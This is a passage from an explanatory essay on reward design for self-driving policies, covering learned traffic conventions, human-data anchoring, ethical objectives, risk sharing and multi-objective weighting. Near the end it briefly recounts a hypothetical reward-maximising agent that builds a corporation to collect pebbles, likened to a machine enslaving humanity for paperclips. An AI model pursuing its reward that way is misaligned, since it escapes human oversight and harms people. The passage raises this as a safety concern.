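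The results for priority were worse. In 63 scenarios, one car approached on the main road and another on a side road with a stop line, timed so that they would collide if neither slowed down. The cars never collided, but in 59 per cent of cases the car on the main road gave way to the one on the side road, the reverse of the legal rule. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed its behaviour in only one scenario. The cars had learned to avoid each other, apparently without using the road markings that show human drivers who goes first.

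The car treated pedestrians no better. It stopped for someone waiting at a crosswalk in 39 per cent of 64 scenarios. When the pedestrian was already crossing, it stopped before the crosswalk in 14 per cent of cases, drove behind them in 71 per cent and cut in front of them in 15 per cent. Sisask et al. count both stopping and passing behind as yielding, for a total of 85 per cent, but someone halfway across the road might not feel that a car passing behind them had yielded. The reward has no term for how long a pedestrian waits or how closely a car passes, so training did not reward any courtesy beyond what was needed to avoid a crash.

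### What changing the weights changed

Reward conditioning lets researchers test the effect of a penalty's size directly, because the same network drives with different penalty weights. In the last tenth of the Transformer's training, cars with a low penalty for leaving the road left it more often. Above a weight of 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, raising the penalty made no difference. Too low a penalty can explain the extra accidents below that level, but the accidents that remain at high weights need another explanation, such as a failure to learn or another driver forcing the car off the road.

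Collisions depended on both drivers. Pairs in which both cars had a collision weight below 0.1 made up 1 per cent of all pairs but 8 per cent of collisions. At least one car had a weight that low in 49 per cent of collisions, compared with about 19 per cent expected from random pairing. If one driver was careless, the other's weight made little difference. A company therefore can't fully protect its passengers from reckless drivers by giving its cars a high collision penalty. If it sets the penalty low, it endangers people who had no say in that choice.

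### Conventions people do not share

A policy that trains against copies of itself can become very good at driving among those copies and still be a bad partner for people. Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road. If both move to their own right, or both to their own left, they pass and earn 1 point each. If they choose differently, they collide and lose 1 point each. When a share q of the copies moves right, moving right has an expected reward of

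q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1) = 2q − 1

and moving left has an expected reward of 1 − 2q. If 55 per cent of the copies happen to move right early in training, moving right earns 0.1 on average and moving left loses 0.1. Training makes moving right more common, which raises its advantage further until every copy does it. Had 55 per cent started by moving left, they would all have ended up on the left. The reward is equally satisfied with either outcome, but a human driver who has learned the other convention is not.

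In chess, a strategy that beats a strong copy of itself usually works against other opponents too, because one player's gain is the other's loss. Road users, however, share an interest in avoiding crashes, and they can avoid them in many ways. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that a car rewarded only for arriving safely might learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road.

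The main-road cars that gave way in Tartu had learned a convention of this sort. Two copies of the policy could settle who went first without colliding, but a human on the main road would expect to have priority. The policy also relied on other drivers to cooperate, which they did not always do. On some CARLA routes, it pulled out to pass a vehicle while another was coming the other way. It and the oncoming car braked in time, but then neither made way.

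### Adding a little human driving

One remedy is to pull the policy towards recorded human behaviour while it learns from reward. Cornelisse and colleagues kept the reward as simple as possible, with 1 point for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. They first trained a separate network, the anchor, to imitate short recordings of human driving. They then trained the policy by self-play with a penalty for departing from the anchor:

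loss = reinforcement learning loss + λ × D(anchor, policy)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and λ, here 0.075, is its weight. Suppose the anchor brakes 90 per cent of the time in some situation and otherwise drives on. If the policy also brakes 90 per cent of the time, D is 0. If it brakes half the time, D is 0.37, and at 10 per cent, D is 1.76.

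To test how well the policies would drive alongside people, the researchers placed them among replayed human drivers in 10,000 scenarios. The anchored policy completed 97 per cent of its drives without an accident, even though its anchor, trained on 30 minutes of recordings, completed only 37 per cent. The researchers classed a collision as at-fault only if the policy caused it, because a replayed car may drive into the back of another.

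| Human driving used | At-fault collisions with replayed humans | Left the road with replayed humans | Collisions among copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 0.0% |

The remaining collisions were also milder. The share of at-fault collisions with a change in speed of more than 15 miles per hour, above which the risk of serious injury rises substantially, fell from 23.3 per cent without human data to 2 per cent with it. Because collisions were also less frequent, the number of severe ones fell from about 50 in 10,000 scenarios to about one. In 200 especially difficult scenarios, however, the policies anchored to human data still caused collisions 2.1 to 2.8 per cent of the time, and they left the road more often than the policy without human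 data.

Much of the improvement came from slowing down. The policy without human data finished its drives in 3.8 seconds on average, and the anchored one took 6.4. The study used a discount factor of 0.99 for each tenth of a second, so arriving at the earlier time makes the goal worth about 30 per cent more. The reward had no explicit term for speed, but discounting favoured early arrival, and tailgating and cutting in were penalised only if they ended in a crash. In the videos, the anchored cars kept longer following distances and gave way at junctions more often.

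A year earlier, *SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) used a large pretrained model of human traffic as the anchor. This raised the score from 0.710 to 0.741 on a benchmark that measures how closely simulated traffic resembles Waymo's recordings. The distance between the recorded path and the closest of several simulated paths fell from 12.7 to 4.1 metres. The score for simulated pedestrians and cyclists rose even more, from 0.648 to 0.729. Almost all of the gain came from the divergence penalty. An extra reward for actions that were likely under the pretrained model added little, and with the penalty in place, removing the reward for reaching the goal did not make the traffic less realistic.

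Human drivers also speed and tailgate, though, and a policy anchored to their driving can learn these habits. If most drivers in the recordings pass parked vans too fast, the penalty encourages the policy to do the same. Cornelisse and colleagues reduced this risk by using only recordings of Waymo's own vehicles driven by experts, partly because they had no guarantee that the surrounding motorists drove well. The realism score has a similar weakness. Chang and colleagues found that when sensor noise made a recorded car appear to crash or leave the road, the benchmark gave higher scores to simulated cars that repeated the error.

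Policies can also learn better manners without human demonstrations. In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) instead penalised violations of the main traffic rules during self-play. Their simulator can also stop or remove a car that breaks a rule. They report that one policy ranked first on both nuPlan's standard test and InterPlan, a set of rarer and more interactive scenarios. In a separate test of realism, their simulated traffic was competitive with the best method that uses a human anchor. This approach works only for rules that a program can check. Sisask et al. had not found a general way to calculate whether a car had given way at a stop line, which is one reason they are considering human data.

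### Counting other drivers' gains

In the Gigaflow and Tartu rewards, each car is paid only for its own progress and comfort. It pays for a collision, but it can hold up another driver for free. Earlier work on merging traffic added other people's gains to the reward. Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles that Sympathize with Human Drivers*, borrowed a concept from psychology called social value orientation, which describes how much weight a person gives to the welfare of others. It can be written as an angle φ:

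r = cos φ × own reward + sin φ × others' reward

When φ is 0 degrees a car is entirely selfish, and at 90 degrees only other people's rewards count. Suppose a car on a motorway can slow down to let another join from a slip road. Slowing down lowers its own reward by 1 point and raises the joining driver's by 4. A selfish car keeps its speed. Under the formula above, letting the driver in gives the car a higher combined reward once 4 sin φ is greater than cos φ, which happens at about 14 degrees.

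In their simulations, Toghi, Valiente and colleagues found that altruistic cars made merging safer and improved traffic flow. The selfish cars blocked the slip road because their reward left out the other driver, not because they had failed to learn. But cars that were too altruistic also made traffic flow worse, so somebody still had to choose the angle that sets how altruistic a car is.

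## Turning societal values into separate objectives

An altruism angle is easy to put into a formula once someone has decided that other drivers' delays matter and how to measure them. The instruction to "respect society's values" is much harder to use because training needs a number for every step of the drive. Designers have to work out what a value protects and for whom, then find a quantity in the simulator that measures it.

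Researchers often leave the value itself vague. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, reviewed several dozen papers and found no explicit ethical specification in most of them. Several of the experiments used simple grid worlds, and some had little obvious connection with ethics, such as one in which a robot chef learned to cook meals its owner would like.

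### What laws and guidelines settle

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving published 20 rules in 2017. Under these rules, preventing injury to people comes before preventing damage to animals or property, and a car in an unavoidable accident may not distinguish between people by features such as age or sex. The commission rejected offsetting one victim against another but accepted that programming cars to reduce the overall number of injuries might be justifiable.

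A 2021 law put similar principles into section 1e of the German Road Traffic Act. According to Hölzer's *Enter Technico* (2025), a driverless car needs an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If some harm is unavoidable, the system must consider the importance of what is at stake, with human life first. If every option endangers human life, it must not weigh people by personal characteristics. Section 1e covers how the car works, not liability for crashes, which falls under other laws.

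This means a vector reward needs separate objectives for injury and property damage, so that injury can come first. Age and sex must not change how much an injury counts, although a car may still need to recognise a child to predict where the child will run. But the duty to avoid and reduce harm sets no numerical limit on risk, and taken literally, it would make a car wait for the street to clear at every row of parked vans.

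Technical regulations can be more exact. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, allows a car to swerve away from an imminent collision only if swerving is at least as safe as braking for the occupants and everyone else, doesn't cause a collision with another road user, and doesn't force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard. A designer could test each of these conditions in a simulator. Hölzer, who works on driving ethics at Mercedes-Benz, concludes that braking should be the default because a car can rarely predict the results of swerving well enough.

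According to Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp's *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), the European Commission's expert group treated dilemmas in its 2020 report as an extreme case of ordinary risk management, which it said should follow shared ethical principles. The group also wanted pedestrians and cyclists to have a similar level of protection to other road users. Designers can therefore measure the risk to each person throughout a drive, but they still have to decide whether "similar" means equal risk per kilometre travelled or equal risk each time a car passes.

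### Asking the public

Nick Reed, of the consultancy Reed Mobility, proposes *ethical goal functions*, which express how society expects automated vehicles to behave. Regulators would govern them, and the people who live where the vehicles operate would decide their content through public deliberation. Reed's project tried out this process with a survey and workshops about self-driving city buses, according to Connected Automated Driving's *How to deliver safe, ethical, equitable road use with automated vehicles* (2023).

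The proposal specifies who decides, but the organisers still have to ask questions whose answers are precise enough for a designer to set a weight or a limit. General agreement that safety matters would not be enough, but the organisers could show people the figures for the parked vans and ask how much extra travel time they would accept to prevent one serious injury.

The Moral Machine, an online survey, had a narrower scope but far more participants. They saw accidents that a driverless car could not avoid and chose whom it should spare. The survey collected about 40 million answers in ten languages from 233 countries and territories. One of the participants' strongest preferences was to save the larger group, and they also tended to favour the young and people of high social status.

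These preferences depended heavily on the options available. Hölzer describes a smaller study by Bigman and Gray that also let people choose equal treatment. The share who would save the person of higher status fell from 79.7 to 12.7 per cent, and 61.1 per cent preferred to treat all ages equally. Even the preference for saving more people is disputed. In a 2025 book, Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair wrote that 81.6 per cent of participants still preferred to save more people when they could choose equal treatment. In Hölzer's reading of the study's supplement, 81.6 per cent chose equal treatment and 17.9 per cent chose to save more lives.

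Hubert Etienne has also criticised the survey for recording fickle and contradictory judgements (summarised in Rigley, 2022, *When AI Ethics Goes Astray*). Even consistent answers would only show what people prefer, which isn't enough to establish what a car ought to do. Section 1e rules out any weighting by age or status. Current sensors cannot reliably detect either, and they cannot always count the people in a group. The survey also treated each death as certain, so designers can learn almost nothing from it about the small risks of ordinary driving.

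Paulo and Kirchmair would still use public preferences, but check them against moral theories and use human rights to settle disagreements. On age, Moral Machine participants favoured the young, while moral theories differ. A utilitarian might save the person with more years ahead, but a follower of Kant would refuse to distinguish by age. Paulo and Kirchmair then apply the right to equal treatment and conclude that age should not count. Hölzer objects that human rights can rule out some policies without determining which of the rest to choose.

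Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020) point out in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* that people won't use cars whose behaviour they find unacceptable, but a car that copies public attitudes may also copy the public's prejudices. They suggest starting from the claims that road users have on the car. A pedestrian's claim to safety may be stronger than a passenger's because a collision would injure her more. Evans and colleagues also count, as one factor among others, that a passenger may expect some loyalty from her own car. Starting from claims at least makes designers list who is affected before they choose what to measure.

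### Duties and good deeds

Laws and workshops produce sentences, which designers then have to turn into reward. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, define a moral value v as a pair:

v = (N, E)

N is a set of norms, each of which forbids, permits or requires an action. E rates actions from −1 (strongly damages the value) to 1 (strongly promotes it). A forbidden action must have a negative rating, and a required action must have a rating of zero or higher. E is included because some good actions go beyond duty. For example, if no rule requires a driver to let a bus pull out, doing so is praiseworthy but driving on is not wrong.

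Each part becomes a reward. Every broken norm costs 1 point, and a praiseworthy action earns its rating:

R_v = −(number of norms broken) + max(0, E)

Suppose designers want to express consideration for cyclists, and the only norm forbids passing within 1.5 metres.

| Action | Rating E | Reward from norms | Reward for praise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass with 1 metre of room | −0.8 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
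| Sound the horn, then pass with 1.5 metres | −0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pass quietly with 1.5 metres | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait behind until the next lane is empty | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues chose not to penalise behaviour that is blameworthy but permitted, such as using the horn. Designers who want to discourage rude but legal driving would have to add a norm against it or count negative ratings.

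The ethical reward, R_v, stays separate from the task reward, R₀, so the policy has a vector reward (R₀, R_v). Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that finds litter blocking its way to work. It can throw the litter aside, perhaps hitting someone, or carry it to a bin. The agent loses 1 point of R₀ for each step before it arrives and 1 point of R_v for hitting someone, and it gains 1 point of R_v for using the bin. If the trip to the bin takes three extra steps, the agent loses 3 points of R₀ and gains 1 of R_v, so a plain sum would favour throwing the litter aside. The researchers therefore calculate a weight for R_v large enough to give it priority over R₀.

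They call a policy ethical if it breaks no norms and earns as much praise as possible. The agent's own task matters only for choosing among such policies. This works in the litter example because the agent can put the litter in the bin only once. It fails in the cyclist example if the car earns praise for every second it waits. At 0.5 points a second, a minute behind the cyclist earns 30 points, so the policy that earns the most praise never overtakes. Giving the reward once, when the car completes a pass through an empty lane, would fix this.

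The definition also assumes that at least one policy can satisfy every norm, which is not always true in traffic. Suppose a van breaks down beside a solid line, and one norm forbids crossing the line while another forbids blocking the road. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set genuine dilemmas aside, following Stuart Russell's view that these have good arguments on every side, so a machine that chooses wrongly does no more harm than a person would. But most conflicts between traffic rules are less evenly balanced. If nobody is coming, crossing the line is clearly better than blocking the road for an hour, yet each breaks one norm and receives the same 1-point penalty.

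### The risk to each road user

Norms work well for actions that a car can avoid altogether, but less well for physical harm, because designers have to decide how much risk each person should bear. Geisslinger and colleagues, at the Technical University of Munich, built a planner that calculates this risk. It generates many possible paths, scores them, follows the one with the best score and plans again a moment later. The planner doesn't use reinforcement learning, but a simulator could calculate the same risks and give them to a policy as separate objectives.

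For each path, a neural network predicts where the other road users will be, as a spread of probabilities around the likeliest positions. From this the planner calculates the probability of a collision, p, and multiplies it by the estimated harm, H, on a scale from 0 to 1:

risk = p × H

The harm depends largely on how much the collision changes a person's speed. When road users A and B collide, the change for A is

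Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2v_A v_B cos α)

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions. Suppose a 1,500-kilogram car at 54 km/h runs into the back of a cyclist who is riding at 18 km/h and weighs 90 kilograms with the bicycle. The difference in speed is 10 metres per second. The cyclist's speed changes by about 9.4 metres per second and the car's by about 0.6.

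An S-shaped curve converts this into the probability of a serious injury:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the coefficients to American crash records, with separate models for people in vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. The term c_area depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. They left out property damage and personal characteristics such as age, and they deliberately avoided ranking death against a lifelong injury. Leaving out age follows the German rules, but the same impact is more likely to kill an 80-year-old than a 30-year-old, so a model fitted to everyone underestimates the danger to older pedestrians.

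The risk changes along the path. One second ahead, p might be 4 in a million and H 0.7, for a risk of 2.8 millionths. Half a second later, p might be 10 in a million and H 0.6, for a risk of 6 millionths. The planner uses the highest value, 6 millionths, for the whole path, because adding the values would count the same possible collision more than once.

Geisslinger and colleagues also include a *maximum acceptable risk* in their planner. If any paths stay below it and meet the other requirements, the planner chooses among them by weighing risk, comfort and progress. Otherwise, it chooses based on risk alone. The researchers do not recommend a particular maximum and think society should agree on one.

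### Sharing the risk of overtaking

Once each person's risk has a number, designers need a rule for comparing ways of sharing it. Suppose a car can overtake a cyclist in three ways, with these invented risks in millionths:

| Way of overtaking | Cyclist | Occupants | Total | Higher of the two | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close | 6 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Use the other lane | 3 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
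| Straddle the line | 5.5 | 5.5 | 11 | 5.5 | 0 |

Minimising total risk favours passing close to the cyclist. The cyclist then bears six-sevenths of the risk, although only the occupants gain from overtaking. Protecting whoever is worst off favours using the other lane, because nobody's risk then exceeds 5. This raises the total risk by 1 and exposes the occupants to more danger from oncoming traffic.

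Equality favours straddling the line, although that option has the highest total risk. Using the other lane dominates it by lowering the risk to both parties, from 5.5 to 3 for the cyclist and from 5.5 to 5 for the occupants. This illustrates what philosophers call the *levelling-down objection*, that a rule based only on equality can favour making some people worse off without helping anyone.

Geisslinger and colleagues combine the principles in a weighted sum:

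risk cost = w_B × (average risk − responsibility discount) + w_E × average difference in risk + w_M × (greatest harm)^k

The average risk stands for the total, and the average difference covers every pair of road users. The exponent k is at least 1.

The term for the worst-off ignores the probability of harm and uses only its severity. It therefore rates a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm 0.8 as better than a one-in-a-million chance of harm 0.9, though the first risk is nearly 900 times as large. Geisslinger and colleagues want to keep very severe outcomes from being discounted because they are unlikely. The average risk partly corrects for the term's neglect of probability.

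The responsibility discount reduces how much a person's risk counts if that person helped to create it. With a discount of 30 per cent, a risk of 6 counts as 4.2 in the average. The discount can apply to someone who breaks traffic rules, drives a heavy vehicle, or had room to avoid the collision. It never reaches 100 per cent, so everyone's risk still counts to some extent. Geisslinger and colleagues hope it will deter people from stepping in front of driverless cars just because they know the cars will stop.

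Adding the principles together doesn't remove the problem with equality. With equal weights, no discount and the higher risk in place of the greatest harm, passing close gets a penalty of 3.5 + 5 + 6 = 14.5. Using the other lane (4 + 2 + 5) and straddling the line (5.5 + 0 + 5.5) both get 11. Any extra weight on equality would make the car straddle the line, which is riskier for both parties than using the other lane. The sum can also penalise an improvement in safety. If passing close put the occupants at no risk and left the cyclist's risk unchanged, the average would fall by 0.5 but the difference would rise by 1.

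*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada et al., 2026) recounts a related criticism from *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (Kirchmair and Paulo, 2023) that the planner takes some principles out of context and that they can directly oppose each other. A designer can at least avoid levelling down by discarding every dominated option before comparing differences. This is easier if the cyclist's risk and the occupants' risk are separate objectives. If training uses only a fairness score, the designer can't tell from that score whether a policy became fairer by protecting the cyclist or by endangering the occupants.

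### What the planner did in simulation

Geisslinger and colleagues tested their planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and some written to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish version that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard version that ignored risk. They gave equal weight to all the ethical principles except responsibility, which they left out because the simulated road users could not react to the car.

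Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the car's own risk was similar under the ethical and selfish versions of the planner. The ethical version gave other road users much lower risks, especially pedestrians and cyclists, although they still faced more risk than people in vehicles. But in the simulated accidents, total harm to other road users was similar under both versions, which Geisslinger and colleagues attribute to errors in the risk model and the small number of accidents. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the planner redistributes the risk it estimates than that it reduces injuries.

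Tolksdorf and colleagues argue that the planner assesses risk only from the car's point of view. When a car overtakes through another driver's blind spot, its sensors may show enough room, but the other driver doesn't know it is there. She may move over, and even if she doesn't, she may be frightened when the car cuts in. They also say the planner ignores differences in how badly each side would be hurt. This second criticism seems mistaken, since the formula for Δv gives the cyclist and the car very different values.

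Their own planner estimates how uncertain other road users are about where the car will go. They ran it in 683 scenarios with merging, motorway driving and turns at junctions. Minimising the average of the car's risk and other people's, instead of the car's risk alone, raised the car's risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. Considering only other people's risk gave the worst overall result, because it put the car in much more danger. These percentages depend on levels of uncertainty that the researchers set by hand, and the other vehicles in the simulation did not react.

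### What the objectives can miss

Some values have no good measure. A car that passes fast and close can terrify a cyclist without touching her. Designers can penalise small gaps and high speeds, but her fear also depends on whether she heard the car coming. Responsibility is even harder to measure. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that a pedestrian may run into the road out of carelessness or because somebody is chasing her. A planner that checks only whether she broke a traffic rule would give less weight to her risk in both cases.

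Other values do not belong in the reward. Hölzer mentions people who cannot afford driverless cars, rural areas without access to them, and drivers who may lose their jobs. A driving policy cannot change any of this by steering or braking differently, so companies and governments have to deal with it.

The double counting that Knox and colleagues warned about becomes more likely as the list of objectives grows. Suppose separate norms forbid passing within 1.5 metres of a cyclist, endangering a vulnerable road user, and overtaking without enough room. Under the formula of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, one close pass breaks all three and loses 3 points, while running a red light loses 1. This matters only when the policy can't avoid breaking a norm. The car may then run the light because the norms on cyclists overlap. Designers can look for such overlaps by changing one thing in a simulated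 drive, such as the gap to the cyclist, and checking which objectives change with it.

The objectives can also leave people out. Tolksdorf and colleagues calculate the risk of the car colliding with each road user, but not the risk of those road users colliding with one another. If the car cuts in front of a van, the van brakes and a motorcyclist hits it, the motorcyclist's injury does not appear in any objective. A planner that gives each vehicle one risk value counts a full bus the same as a car with only a driver. Children are more likely to be missing than adults because, as Hölzer notes, smaller objects are harder for sensors to detect.

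Adding people to the list can create a different problem if the planner averages their risks. Geisslinger and colleagues divide the total risk by the number of road users so that busy scenes don't automatically score worse. In the overtaking example, passing close has an average risk of 3.5. If 18 other people are nearby and face no risk, the average falls to 0.35, although the cyclist is in just as much danger. The planner also weighs risk against progress, so a much smaller time saving could now offset this average risk. A separate objective for the cyclist's risk would stay at 6 however many people were nearby.

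Training a policy in a simulator has one advantage over using a planner that counts only the people it detects, because the simulator has everyone's position. The reward can penalise the danger to a woman hidden behind a parked van before the car's sensors could detect her. The policy can then learn to slow down near vans, but only if the designers have put people behind some of them.

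## Combining objectives with weights, and whether one reward is enough

Designers who have a separate figure for each objective still need a rule for choosing between policies. The most common rule is *linear scalarisation*, which multiplies each objective by a weight and adds the results. The weighted sums in ordinary driving rewards are linear scalarisations too, but their designers usually add the objectives together before anyone has seen which trade-offs are available. If designers keep the objectives separate, they can work out what each weight would make the car do.

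### What each weight buys

The four ways of passing the parked vans need only one weight. Let w be the number of seconds per pass that someone would give up to avoid one serious injury per million passes. Each option then has a cost in seconds, and the policy with the lowest cost is the one with the highest weighted return:

cost = w × injuries per million passes + seconds lost per pass

| w | Keep speed | Slow down | Crawl | Wait | Lowest cost |
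|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 4.4 | 20.4 | 120 | Keep speed |
| 10 | 100 | 24 | 38 | 120 | Slow down |
| 57 | 570 | 118 | 122.6 | 120 | Slow down |
| 100 | 1,000 | 204 | 200 | 120 | Wait |

Keeping speed and slowing down have the same penalty when 10w = 2w + 4, which gives w = 0.5. Slowing down and waiting have the same penalty when 2w + 4 = 120, which gives w = 58. The car keeps its speed if w is below 0.5, slows down if w is between 0.5 and 58, and waits if w is above 58. It never crawls, because crawling has a lower penalty than slowing down only when w is above 80, and a lower penalty than waiting only when w is below about 56, and no weight meets both conditions.

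Valuing an hour of delay at $18 converts these weights into prices. At w = 0.5, preventing one injury is worth half a million seconds of delay, which is about 139 hours, or the $2,500 from the earlier example. At w = 58, it is worth about 16,100 hours, or $290,000, which is one-fortieth of the $11.6 million that the US Department of Transportation used for a death. If a designer priced a serious injury any higher, the car would wait two minutes at every row of vans.

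With these invented figures, a small change in the weight around 58 raises the delay from 4 seconds to 120, and no weight gives a delay in between. A designer who tuned the weight by watching the trained car would see it either slow briefly or stop for two minutes, and might wrongly conclude that no compromise was possible.

### Why no weight selects crawling

Each of the four options is a point on a graph, with injuries on the horizontal axis and seconds on the vertical axis. Combinations with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and w sets its slope. To find the lowest sum, we slide this line towards the origin until it touches only the last remaining point. The line can stop at an outer corner but not at a point in a dent between two corners. A straight line from slowing down to waiting passes through 1.8 injuries at 15.6 seconds. Crawling also causes 1.8 injuries but takes 20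 seconds, so it lies in a dent and no value of w selects it.

The options that a sliding line can reach make up the *convex hull*. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, in *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, define it as the policies that have the highest weighted return for at least one choice of weights. If crawling took 12 seconds instead of 20, it would be on the hull, and the car would crawl whenever w was between 40 and 60.

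The car could also achieve a delay of 15.6 seconds. If it slows down 90 per cent of the time and waits the other 10 per cent, it causes 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 injuries per million passes and loses 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 120 = 15.6 seconds on average. This matches the injury risk of crawling and saves 4.4 seconds. Crawling was on the Pareto front only because the car had to choose one of four fixed options, and if the car can mix them, this mixture dominates crawling.

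*Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows more generally that, in problems with discounted rewards, the returns that policies can achieve form a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents. Every point on its front is therefore optimal for some set of weights, but other points may be optimal for the same weights. At w = 58, slowing down, waiting and every mixture of the two have a weighted total of exactly 120 seconds, so training with that weight does not favor the 90–10 mixture over the others.

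People might also dislike the mixture. Drivers behind the car couldn't predict whether it would stop for two minutes, and a woman behind the vans would face a risk of either two in a million or zero, depending on chance. If residents prefer crawling because it is predictable, the table is missing an objective, and adding predictability could put crawling on the hull. The car could also choose based on its surroundings rather than at random, for example by waiting outside schools and slowing down elsewhere.

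### The dispute over a single reward

In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues at DeepMind proposed that maximising a reward is enough to produce the abilities associated with intelligence. For example, a squirrel that tries to minimise its hunger needs to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and plan for winter. DeepMind's AlphaZero program learned many aspects of Go from a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing. The researchers define reward as a single number and note that it can represent a weighted combination of objectives. They treat multi-objective learning as a special case and expect a solution to the general problem of maximising reward to cover it.

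Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that a single reward is a special case, a vector with one entry. A method that handles vectors can therefore also handle single rewards, whereas adding up a vector's entries loses information. They add that no linear weighting selects options in a dent of the Pareto front, as with crawling. They also raise a safety concern about Silver and colleagues' hypothetical agent, which gets 1 point for every round pebble it collects and eventually learns to build a corporation to collect more. The agent reminds them of a well-known thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine enslaves humanity to make paperclips.

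The two groups are partly answering different questions. *Reward is enough* is about ability, and a very able driver can still drive unethically. Consistent with the paper's hypothesis, a car rewarded only for distance might become excellent at predicting traffic, since a crash would end the drive, and still frighten cyclists. In a footnote, Silver and colleagues distinguish their claim from the older *reward hypothesis*, which holds that rewards can represent all goals. Someone designing a driving policy needs to know whether the reward hypothesis holds for the goals society sets for cars.

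### When the weights change

Vamplew and colleagues give the example of a car trained on one reward that combines travel time, comfort, safety and fuel. If fuel becomes much more expensive, engineers have to rewrite the reward and train the policy again. A multi-objective method can learn a set of policies for different weights in advance, so the car can switch policies as soon as the price changes.

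There is good reason to measure the objectives separately, but a single reward can also adapt. A policy trained with reward conditioning, as in Gigaflow, learns from an ordinary weighted sum at every step and still drives differently when the reward weights change. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues more generally that context-dependent weights can become part of the state, so the car could, for example, observe the price of fuel.

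The designers have to know in advance which weights may change, and they have to train the policy on a suitable range of them. If they guess wrong, retraining may be affordable, as the low cost of the Gigaflow run suggests, but testing a new policy thoroughly would probably cost much more. Engineers would also have to test a policy stored for times when fuel is expensive, so preparing it in advance saves time only if they have already tested it.

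### Seeing what the policy traded

Separate objectives can also make decisions easier to explain. At w = 58, slowing down and waiting both have a total penalty of 120 seconds. An investigator who sees only this total can't tell whether the car delayed its passenger by two minutes or exposed somebody to a two-in-a-million risk. Vamplew and colleagues argue that a system with one objective can explain an action only by reporting what it perceived and that the action had the highest reward. With separate objectives, it can also report the trade-off it made and what it would have done under a different trade-off.

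Designers can get part of this benefit without multi-objective training, as with the separate value channels in *DriveZero*. A commenter on Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert's *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important* asked whether any method that turns a vector into one score is just single-objective learning with a more complicated objective. The commenter still thought keeping the vector was useful because people can inspect it and can change the rule for combining its values while the system runs.

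Smith and colleagues warn that adding objectives may not make a policy's behaviour easier to predict, because the number of ways objectives can combine grows exponentially. Vamplew and colleagues expect designers to find several rewards easier to specify than one that captures everything, but they accept that practical advantages don't refute a theoretical hypothesis.

### Limits and fair shares

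A weighted sum cannot represent some preferences. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) describe a *utility function* u, which turns a policy's vector of returns into one number and need not be linear. They stress that a non-linear u must be applied to the returns, not to the reward at each step.

Suppose a route has two stretches, and on each one the car can put 4 units of risk either on cyclists or on its passengers. The designers want to keep the larger of the two groups' total risks as low as possible. If the cyclists bear the risk both times, the totals are 8 and 0. If each group bears it once, the totals are 4 and 4, which is better. A reward that subtracted the larger risk on each stretch would subtract 4 twice in both cases, so both would get the same reward.

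A single reward can solve this problem if the state includes the running totals. The car's only reward is then a penalty at the end of the drive, equal to the larger total. This makes learning harder because the state is larger and the reward comes late.

Limits on averages are a more serious problem for the single-reward side. Suppose a city permits at most 1.9 serious injuries per million passes and wants as little delay as possible within that limit. Slowing down causes 2 injuries and crawling causes 1.8, so the city prefers crawling. Now suppose the cars wait at half of the rows of vans, chosen at random, and either slow down or crawl at the other half:

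| Policy | Injuries per million passes | Average delay in seconds | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always slow down | 2 | 4 | No |
| Always crawl | 1.8 | 20 | Yes |
| Half slow down, half wait | 1 | 62 | Yes |
| Half crawl, half wait | 0.9 | 70 | Yes |

Both mixtures are within the limit, so the city prefers the faster one, which includes slowing down. Adding the same amount of waiting to each option has reversed the city's preference between slowing down and crawling.

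No single reward can produce this reversal. If crawling has a higher expected return than slowing down, then an even chance of crawling or waiting also has a higher expected return than an even chance of slowing down or waiting. The city's preference violates *independence*, the principle that mixing the same third option into two others should not change which of them is better. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* describes this conflict for goals with a risk budget. It also cites a 2022 proof by Miura that vector rewards can express strictly more than single rewards.

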